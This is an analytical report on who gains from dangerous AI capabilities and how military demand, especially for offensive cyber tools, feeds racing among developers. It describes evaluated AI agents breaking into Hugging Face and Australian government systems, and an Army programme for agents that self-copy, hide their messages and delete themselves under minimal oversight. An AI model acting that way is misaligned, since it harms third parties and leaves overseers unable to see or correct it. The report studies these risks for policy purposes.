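# Who benefits from dangerous AI capabilities, and how military interest drives racing

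## What a dangerous capability is, and what racing means

A small number of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, now build systems that can write software, search it for flaws and work on a task for long periods without help. Some of these abilities could do great damage, and the developers class them as dangerous. Armed forces and intelligence agencies still want several of them, suppliers can sell them, and politicians can promise voters a lead in them. All of these groups are stakeholders, meaning people or organizations that gain or lose depending on whether a capability is developed.

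Critics fear that military interest in AI speeds up a contest in which each side takes risks it would otherwise avoid, and that agreements to slow down will fail if they ignore who benefits from speed. Much of the disagreement about this arises because people call almost any strong AI system dangerous and almost any rivalry a race, and then argue about the evidence while using the same words to mean different things.

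### Capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe, large-scale harm, either because someone misuses it or because the system acts on its own. Different groups list different capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, discusses deception, power seeking and self-replication, and mentions persuasion and writing malware as further candidates. Developers keep shorter lists because they have to set a test and a consequence for every entry.

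The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety policy, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the AI to the harm, evaluations must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe by this definition, new, and either immediate or irreparable. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research.

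These criteria leave out much that an army might want. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025 because it did not meet them. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Target selection and mass surveillance appear on neither list. A developer's framework therefore covers what that developer has agreed to test for, but can omit capabilities that could do harm in military hands.

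A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. Setting it in advance commits the developer before it knows which product the rule will delay. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that the score approximates what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper testing by experts. The group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

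The framework has two levels. High capabilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier; Critical capabilities open a route with no real precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit hacking today, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human involved.
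- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

Specialists call an unknown flaw of this sort a zero-day because defenders have had no days to fix it. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For a Critical model, the 2025 text also committed the company to halt further development until it had specified which safeguards would be enough.

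On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone no higher than High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated the model Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In trials led by human experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating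 system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026), and planned to open advanced cybersecurity work at first only to a small group of testers.

The threshold partly explains why OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new safeguards to both Astra's possible rating and a separate incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

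There is also evidence that companies loosen their thresholds. The company that sets them also runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The beta version of OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing any model whose risk stayed above "medium" once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version replaced that limit with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI released Astra on the basis of that judgement. In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In mid-August 2026, when Astra was already close to that level, Constantin reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

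### Why the same skill serves defence and attack

A capability is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends, or both defence and attack. Hacking is a clear example. A security tester checking a browser looks for a place where the code mishandles its input and works out which input triggers the fault. To prove that the fault matters, the tester often writes an exploit, a small program that uses it to control the machine. An attacker goes through the same steps but then uses the flaw secretly, while the tester reports it so that the software's maintainers can repair it. Astra found two zero-days during testing, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. The model's skill would have been the same if OpenAI had kept them for an attack.

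A developer therefore cannot easily remove a model's offensive skills through training while keeping its defensive ones, but it can sort requests and users. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI plans to give defenders it trusts wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Some forbidden requests still get through, and the company warns that its checks will sometimes block legitimate security work. It has also announced a council of advisers to help it distinguish useful capability from misuse.

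Sorting by user leaves a gap where states are concerned. The safeguards planned in the 2025 framework address two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend). The framework's High level for biology refers to terrorism by non-state actors. An armed force that lawfully buys access and uses it to break into a rival's power grid does not obviously fit either source of harm, yet the people who depend on the grid suffer the same harm whoever attacks it. An intelligence agency also has a reason to leave flaws unrepaired, because it can no longer use a flaw once the maintainers fix it. So "dual-use" does not guarantee that both defence and attack will benefit, since someone has to choose whether to fix each flaw or keep it for attack.

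### Racing, competition and arms races

Racing means speeding up and accepting more risk than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will get there first. A company that works overtime to release a better model before Christmas is engaged in ordinary competition. It is racing if it also skips a safety test it would have run if it had no rival.

Grey and Segerie describe how competition turns into racing. A developer cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its own prospects and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, with less safety than any of them wanted. Grey and Segerie also point out that drug companies compete fiercely under heavy time pressure but rarely do this, because regulators require trials before a drug reaches the market and a harmful drug exposes its maker to enormous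 legal claims. Competition therefore leads to racing only when there is a large prize for being first and no minimum safety standard that all competitors must meet.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, make a similar distinction. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want a market in which many companies can succeed rather than a race with one winner, and they propose that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The distinction is sound, though convenient for a company that intends to keep competing, because how much a developer will risk depends heavily on what it expects to lose by coming second.

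Racing is hard to observe because nobody can see how careful a developer would have been without rivals. The best evidence comes from rules and decisions in which the developer names a rival's conduct as the reason. For example, the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI must admit it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. Within those limits, OpenAI may respond to a rival as a racing developer would. But the pressure to race can be resisted. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work and, as People Matters reports, acknowledged that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

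In an arms race in the strict sense, states build up weapons or forces, and each builds faster because of what the other has built. Two governments that buy drones for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race, and neither are two companies that compete for customers. One common cause is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. An arms race need not involve racing as defined above. Two navies can try to outbuild each other for decades and still put every ship through its sea trials. The phrase "AI arms race" conflates competition, racing and arms races. A rise in technology companies' spending on data centres is evidence of competition, but further evidence is needed to show that safety has suffered, and different evidence to show that one government acted because of another.

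### Using a capability, holding it, selling it

Stakeholders can want a dangerous capability for different reasons. The most obvious is to use it. A military hacking unit wants to break into a foreign network, and a bank's security team wants to find security flaws in its own systems before thieves do.

A state may also want a capability that it hopes never to use. It may want to deter a rival, which requires the rival to know roughly what it would face. Or it may want to deny the rival the capability, which calls for secrecy, export restrictions and tight security around the models. Denial may be temporary. In a plan for cybersecurity policy, OpenAI predicts that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long, since techniques spread and competitors adapt. Denial looks most urgent to people who expect the first developer of sufficiently advanced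 AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine.

Finally, a developer or defence contractor makes money by selling a capability, whether or not the customer ever uses it.

An agreement that binds everyone affects its parties differently depending on which of these motives they have. A state that holds a capability only to deter or outpace one rival loses little by giving it up, provided it can verify that the rival has done the same. A state that uses the capability against third parties loses that use even if every signatory complies. A seller loses revenue, though it need not fall behind competitors who face the same limit. One organisation can have several of these motives at once, and its public statements about deterrence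 may not reveal how much it values using the capability.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that military and political interest makes AI more dangerous, and that efforts to slow AI development must account for that interest, depends on four premises, each of which could be false.

1. **Some actors gain from capabilities that endanger others.** This would be false if armed forces, agencies and suppliers could get the same benefits from systems that pose no risk of severe harm.
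2. **They have the means to get these capabilities developed sooner, or with fewer limits.** This would be false if developers would have built the same systems, at the same time and with the same restrictions, without their money, contracts or pressure.
3. **Rivals respond by speeding up.** This would be false if rivals' pace followed their own plans, funds and supply of chips, and did not change when they learned what others were doing.
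4. **Speed costs safety.** This would be false if developers who moved faster tested and protected their systems as well as they would have done with more time.

Companies or states that want to coordinate must therefore win these actors' consent, limit their influence or give them something in exchange.

The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. If the second is false, the conclusion fails, since an agreement can safely ignore people who want a dangerous capability but cannot hasten it or loosen its limits. If the third is false, a narrower conclusion still holds, because a customer who persuades a single developer to lift its restrictions creates a danger even if no rival reacts. The fourth is plausible but hard to measure. Grey and Segerie argue for it from incentives and analogies with other industries, but they do not estimate how much safety is lost for a given gain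 in speed. Astra's safeguards required weeks of delay and extra computing, which shows only that safety work takes time and money, and so a developer in a hurry has a reason to do less of it.

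## The dangerous capabilities that armed forces and intelligence agencies want

The easiest way to judge whether anyone gains from dangerous capabilities is to look at what armed forces and intelligence agencies have asked for, tested or bought. They openly pursue AI that breaks into computers and finds targets. They have little visible use for AI that designs pathogens, and no commander wants a system that deceives its own side. Some traits are harder to judge because nobody would order them for their own sake, but they come with something people do order.

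Much military AI is harmless. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a US House of Representatives committee in May 2026 that the Pentagon's platform for frontier models had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 AI agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). These agents carry out tasks over several steps with little help, and Stanley said one of their jobs was looking up legislation. An army could have a platform and agents like these without any capability that developers class as dangerous.

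### Offensive cyber operations

Breaking into a well-defended network takes skilled people, and every agency has a limited number of them. They have to find a flaw, write an exploit, get in, and stay hidden while they work towards the machine they want to reach. AI agents could raise that limit. Just Security describes how an attacker might release many copies of a highly autonomous agent against a whole sector, such as energy companies, to work through the targets at once. Small AI models left on hacked machines could also make decisions on the spot. This would also help militaries prepare, since access to an enemy's power grid is most useful if operators have it before a war starts.

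The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon wanted AI tools for this kind of preparation against China. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, officials were talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of power grids, utilities and sensitive networks in China and other rival states. The tools would look for software flaws that US forces could exploit in a conflict. A Ukrainian summary, iPress' *Пентагон планує застосування штучного інтелекту у кібершпигунстві проти Китаю*, adds that the system would feed possible targets into military planning and that the Pentagon described the tools as combining offence and defence. The department had not yet decided which companies would take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons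 to Penetrate Chinese Networks*. The Financial Times report is evidence of a specific intention, and it relies on unnamed sources.

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced a much stronger tool, a model called Mythos Preview. It limited access to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for wider release. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to cut it off after the company insisted on limits to military use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency that the Pentagon oversees, was using Mythos anyway. It cited two sources, one of whom said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems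 for flaws.

By August it was clearer what the NSA was using Mythos for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the agency was using the model on an "experimental" basis to test the defences of the US military's own networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials said that critical tests were under way of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that ending the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

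That phrase implies that Mythos is a weapon and that an opponent has something similar or soon will. The US experts cited in the article put China perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, so the official was arguing for keeping a lead as much as for matching a threat. This is one anonymous person's view, but John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, went further in public and said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The article notes that the comparison has limits, because only states held nuclear weapons and the basic technology has changed little in 80 years, whereas private companies build AI and update it constantly. Unlike a warhead, Mythos can also find holes in its owner's defences, and the NSA was using it partly for that.

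The evidence that the NSA has used Mythos in live attacks is weaker. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* both took the report to mean that the NSA was already using it offensively. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), covering the same report, called the use of Mythos in offensive missions unconfirmed. This cautious reading is safer, since the later account in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes tests and a search for weaknesses but no operation.

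Mythos also prompted a more permanent arrangement. In May 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, set up a joint task force. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report, says the task force is meant to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified networks. The NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, and a Cyber Command officer leads the work. Politico's sources said the immediate trigger was models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the task force a necessity and said such tools were becoming essential for both offensive and defensive operations.

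Cyber Command wants strong models, wherever they are made. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the command was building systems that let operators switch between models, including Chinese ones. He said the military's purpose, at some scale, is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". The ability to hack a defended target, which a developer's safety team treats as a reason for restrictions, is the main reason Novotny's operators want a model.

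The people who run and depend on civilian networks bear most of the risk. When Axios asked about civilian targets, Novotny said existing military rules covered them and that a team training a model to "hack an entire country" would know about its hospitals and schools beforehand. Those safeguards protect civilians only if the model behaves as trained and the map of the network is accurate. Americans are also exposed. S&P Global reports that US agencies warned in 2026 about Iranian-affiliated attempts to exploit utilities' control systems and about Russian hackers targeting network devices in energy, communications and finance. At a conference covered by MeriTalk, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, called Mythos the start of "revolutionary warfare". Administration officials there expected foreign adversaries to gain similar capabilities.

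### How far the defensive case holds

Agencies also want these models to protect their own systems. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ..." (Defense One, 2026). This is a politician's account of a private conversation, and it doesn't specify which systems the NSA tested, what access the model started with or what counted as breaking in. If it is even roughly right, the agency had good reason to test the systems before someone else attacked them.

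The Army is also using agents for defence. DefenseScoop reports that Task Force Lexington, which Army Cyber Command set up in April, has teams that use agents every day to hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's networks. Its agents have also tested defences by attacking them in "red team" exercises. Also in April, the Army brought technology companies together for an exercise simulating a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that participants examined whether agents could help hold off continuous cyberattacks.

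The publicly known demand from allies is mostly defensive. British counterparts of the NSA have said that they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it has supplied cyber models to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses OpenAI's tools to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure while under persistent attack. OpenAI clearly benefits from presenting its models as defensive, but some of its evidence comes from users. ENISA and the EU institutions' computer emergency team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. That is a low rate of false alarms,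 but it does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the models missed.

The defensive argument depends on timing. Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. The flaws those tools will find already exist, so a defender with early access can find and repair them before attackers have similar tools. Researchers at Poland's computer emergency team, for example, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers and reported them to the manufacturer. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had been seeing.

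Using a model to find and repair flaws works well when only the defender uses the affected system. If Mythos finds a badly configured server on a classified American network, the NSA can repair it and lose nothing. If the flaw is in a router that both American and Chinese offices use, the agency must choose whether to fix it or keep it for attack, and it will face that choice more often with a stronger model. Success in testing the Pentagon's classified systems is therefore poor evidence of what the agency will do with flaws in commercial software.

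The benefit also depends on which agencies have access. A water company gains nothing from a security flaw that a spy agency finds and keeps secret. In April 2026 the NSA had Mythos, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that warns utilities about attacks, did not. This may reflect slow negotiations between Anthropic and the White House more than a preference for attack over defense.

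The NSA's role in testing makes this more awkward, because the agency is also a customer for models that can hack. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. According to the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the order also had these bodies set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA is probably the most competent judge in government of how well a model can hack, but outsiders cannot check a classified threshold.

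The defensive case therefore justifies giving trusted agencies early access to models that find flaws, and letting them carry out realistic attacks on their own networks. It does not justify every tool built on the same model, because a defender does not need to disable a foreign power station or leave a hidden agent on someone else's computer.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting

Targeting software finds and ranks possible targets, and a person decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. Armed forces want targeting software because it speeds up targeting and lets a small staff do the work of a large one. Autonomous weapons can also keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link, and they let a force use more drones than it has pilots.

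The best-documented example of targeting software is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of a project that began in 2017, when analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for signs of a threat. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting time from days to seconds and, within weeks, enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He was speaking to legislators whose support his office needs, and he gave no error rate or count of civilians harmed. His figures show that commanders value the system highly, but not how many of the strikes would have happened without it or how carefully anyone checked targets produced in seconds.

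Demand for autonomy is also growing. Stanley described a programme for semi-autonomous swarms and called on the Pentagon to learn from Ukraine, which makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. He contrasted that with firing a missile worth millions at a $20,000 drone. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that guidance with near-term deadlines followed two months later. The new command would have a permanent staff with a reason to argue for more autonomous weapons.

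Civilians near the target bear the greatest risk, followed by soldiers whom a machine mistakes for the enemy. Suppliers have tried to set limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

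These limits may affect the weapons less than expected, because many of them do not need a frontier model. Maven began with computer vision, years before today's large language models. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, lists projects from a US government audit, including vehicle sensors that spot and track enemy drones and target recognition for uncrewed boats. Narrow software can do such jobs. Frontier models matter more for planning and for combining intelligence, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's tools within Maven until it replaced them. Military demand for drones is therefore weaker evidence of pressure on frontier developers than demand for hacking capabilities, for which agencies want the strongest general-purpose model itself.

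### Surveillance and influence operations

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. An NSA official quoted by Defense One (2026) in September expected analysts to use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks. The Pentagon also wants to pool more data. Stanley described projects that break down barriers between information held under Title 10 and Title 50, the parts of US law that broadly govern the armed forces and intelligence work.

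Surveillance has always been limited partly by labour. A government that needs a room of analysts to follow one person cannot follow everyone, even if the law permits it. AI that reads messages, recognizes faces and connects records is dangerous because it removes much of the need for that labour. The people under surveillance bear the risk, and they include a government's own citizens if the law or its enforcement is weak.

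Armed forces and intelligence agencies clearly want AI that sifts foreign intelligence, but the evidence that they want it for mass surveillance at home is ambiguous. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance. This shows that officials did not want a supplier to set the limits, but not that they planned to carry out such surveillance. The contracts have been hard to examine. The Intercept (2026) had to go to court for more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many of the pages were heavily redacted. OpenAI says that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance.

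An influence operation is an attempt to change what people in another country believe or do, often without revealing who is behind it. AI could write messages for narrow audiences in many languages and keep up thousands of conversations under invented identities. These campaigns put their targets at risk, as well as voters at home, because online messages rarely stay within one country. The argument that militaries want this capability is based more on their motives than on procurement documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* no longer tracks persuasion, so it would present few obstacles to an agency that did want the capability, though a usage policy might still forbid its use.

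### Automated AI research

An armed force would gain from automated AI research only indirectly. If AI did more of the work of improving AI, better hacking tools and targeting software might arrive sooner. OpenAI tracks this capability closely because AI could develop faster than people can supervise it, which would put nearly everyone at risk.

The documented demand is for finished models. A Pentagon official boasted that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Stanley told Congress that his office should use commercial innovation rather than try to outspend it. But he also described plans for national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts each, where the Pentagon could train the largest and most complex models on classified data. If the Pentagon intends to train its own models, it may come to want the tools that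 speed up training.

None of this is a request for AI that improves itself without supervision. Task Force Lexington is creating agents for roles such as software developer and data engineer, which is ordinary automation. But officials who fear losing a lead of about six months over China have an incentive to welcome whatever would extend it, and automated research is an obvious candidate. If that research moved into classified computing centres, outside evaluators would also find it harder to see how much of it the models were doing.

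### Biological design

Biological weapons have little to offer most modern armed forces. A contagious disease acts slowly, can infect either side's troops and may spread back to the country that released it. An international convention has also banned these weapons since 1975. Some research on pathogens has defensive value, because a military that can predict how a pathogen might change can prepare vaccines and tests. Still, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the ban, so a lack of visible demand is less reassuring than it would be for a capability that states can pursue openly.

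The US government says publicly that it wants to prevent people from using AI models as weapons. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the weaponization of AI models concerning and said that companies had a responsibility to protect them from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). In August the administration told the largest developers that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons. The reviews exempt open models, whose code users can download and customize. An executive at a company briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

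The same reviews are meant to ensure that models cannot break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. They do not check whether models can break into foreign systems, and the NSA was testing Mythos against foreign systems at the time. The military has much less reason to want an exception for itself in biology, because a pathogen that threatens other countries also threatens the United States.

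### The traits behind loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Traits that make this more likely include deceiving the people in charge, acting outside instructions and self-copying to places where nobody can switch the system off. An Army programme called ECHOTRIBBLE suggests that armed forces may want some of these traits, even though they depend on obedience.

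*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed in October, from documents the Army had circulated to possible contractors, that Army Cyber Command wants AI agents that can enter an adversary's network, find a target and "neutralize" it. The documents define this as disabling the target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a scenario in which the agent starts on a laptop, finds other machines on the same network and makes copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. It reports back as little as possible, hides any messages it must send, and destroys itself afterwards, ideally before the victim notices. According to the project page, the agent must "operate with minimal human oversight".

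The Army wants the agent to deceive the enemy and obey the Army, but it is hard to build in deception without weakening obedience. Operators need messages to supervise the agent, and those messages can reveal it to the enemy. If the agent stays silent to avoid detection, its operators can't see what it is doing. If it deletes itself, it removes evidence that the Army would need to learn whether it had done something it shouldn't have. Both problems can arise even if the AI has no aims of its own.

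Another risk is that an agent rewarded in training for getting round obstacles may treat its own side's restrictions as obstacles too. In 2026, AI agents that were not weapons, and that nobody had told to attack anything, broke into both Hugging Face and Australian government computers. We don't know whether training for stealth would make such behaviour more common, but it would certainly make it harder to catch.

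Third parties could be the first to suffer from military AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company and asks whether an agent might pass through an American water utility on the way to its target and disable the utility too. William Marcellino, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, compared the agents with young Marines, whom commanders trust with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to recognize a bad idea. He said that current public AI technology lacks that knowledge.

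On paper, operators can control what the agents attack, and where, by setting triggers in advance. The programme is at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reported that the Army had chosen a proposal, but it is not known whether a working tool exists. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

In April Novotny had told Axios that Cyber Command would never release a tool with no human in the loop. This need not contradict the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, because "human in the loop" can describe very different amounts of control. A human can choose the target and approve the launch but see nothing of what follows. The hackers who used Anthropic's Claude model in September 2025 reportedly worked in roughly this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*,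 people chose the targets and approved the removal of data while the AI did most of the rest, although some researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous as reported. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, argues that agentic AI is changing cyber operations faster than the means to deploy it responsibly are developing, and calls the result a "control deficit".

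The table sorts the capabilities by what armed forces and intelligence agencies want, based mainly on American evidence. It lists long unsupervised operation as a by-product of other capabilities because commanders gain nothing from the lack of supervision itself. They accept it to get stealth, speed or resistance to jamming.

| Capability or trait | What an armed force or agency gains | Evidence of demand | Who bears the risk |
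|---|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | | | |
| Offensive cyber operations | Access to many networks at once, and the means to disable them in a war | Strong: NSA tests, a joint task force and Army contract documents | Utilities, hospitals and anyone else on or near a targeted network |
| Targeting and autonomous weapons | Faster strikes, smaller staffs and drones that work without a radio link | Strong for targeting software, growing for autonomy | Civilians near targets, and soldiers whom a system misidentifies |
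| Surveillance | Quicker use of the data it collects | Strong for foreign intelligence, ambiguous for mass surveillance at home | People under surveillance, including a state's own citizens |
| Influence operations | Cheap messages for narrow audiences | Thin: mostly an argument from motive | Foreign audiences and voters at home |
| **Unwanted** | | | |
| Design of biological weapons | Very little, apart from knowledge useful for defence | US policy aims to deny it to others, but secret demand elsewhere is possible | Everyone, including the state's own troops |
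| Deception of the system's own operators | Nothing | None | Commanders, then whoever the system harms |
| **Unwanted, but liable to come along with something wanted** | | | |
| Long unsupervised operation | Stealth, speed and resistance to jamming | The Army asks for minimal oversight as a means to these ends | Owners of the networks and places that the system passes through |
| Action outside instructions | Nothing directly; it may come with skill at overcoming obstacles | None for the trait, strong for the skill | Third parties, and the force that has to answer for the damage |
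| Uncontrolled spread | Nothing directly; it may come with self-copying inside enemy networks | None for the spread, explicit for self-copying | Anyone with a connected computer |
| Automated AI research without close supervision | Earlier access to better models | Indirect: officials want the newest models and a longer lead | Potentially everyone |

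## Companies, investors and politicians who gain from an AI race

Unlike a commander who wants an AI hacking tool, many people with a stake in military AI don't need any particular capability. Contractors gain when governments spend more, developers gain when governments regulate less, and politicians gain when voters credit them with standing up to China. If these groups can shape policy to suit their interests, they could speed up dangerous work or loosen the limits on it, even where no armed force has asked for that.

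### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard account of how a small group can defeat a large one in politics. Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $500 million and spare each of 100 million people an expected loss of $10. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the developer lost. But the developer has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save $10, especially since people who do nothing get the same protection if others do the work. Olson concluded that self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless something compels or separately rewards them. This soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Her research on shared fisheries and pastures found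 many communities that did cooperate, so Olson's argument describes only a tendency.

AI fits the argument in some ways. There are only a few frontier developers, and each is large enough to lobby alone. Millions of people would suffer if someone hacked a power grid, but they don't know in advance that they would be the victims.

Olson's logic fits AI less well in other ways. AI's benefits are spread over a huge number of users, who would each lose a little from a delay and won't lobby against it either. A severe disaster could also harm a company's own investors and the senators it lobbies, because they depend on the same power grid as everyone else. Olson's logic explains why politics neglects small harms to many people. To explain why lobbyists would risk a catastrophe that could reach them too, we have to add that they think it unlikely or expect a rival to cause it anyway.

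### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the best-known warning about military interests in January 1961. In the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he explains that the United States had no permanent arms industry before the Second World War. By 1961, 3.5 million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of what he called the military-industrial complex. Such influence can arise without a conspiracy when, for example, voters in a town with a missile factory elect politicians who support building missiles.

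Eisenhower also thought the country needed this industry to counter the Soviet Union. Teaching American History's introduction to his *Farewell Address (1961)* notes that critics can fault him for overlooking how his own nuclear weapons policy had helped the military-industrial complex grow.

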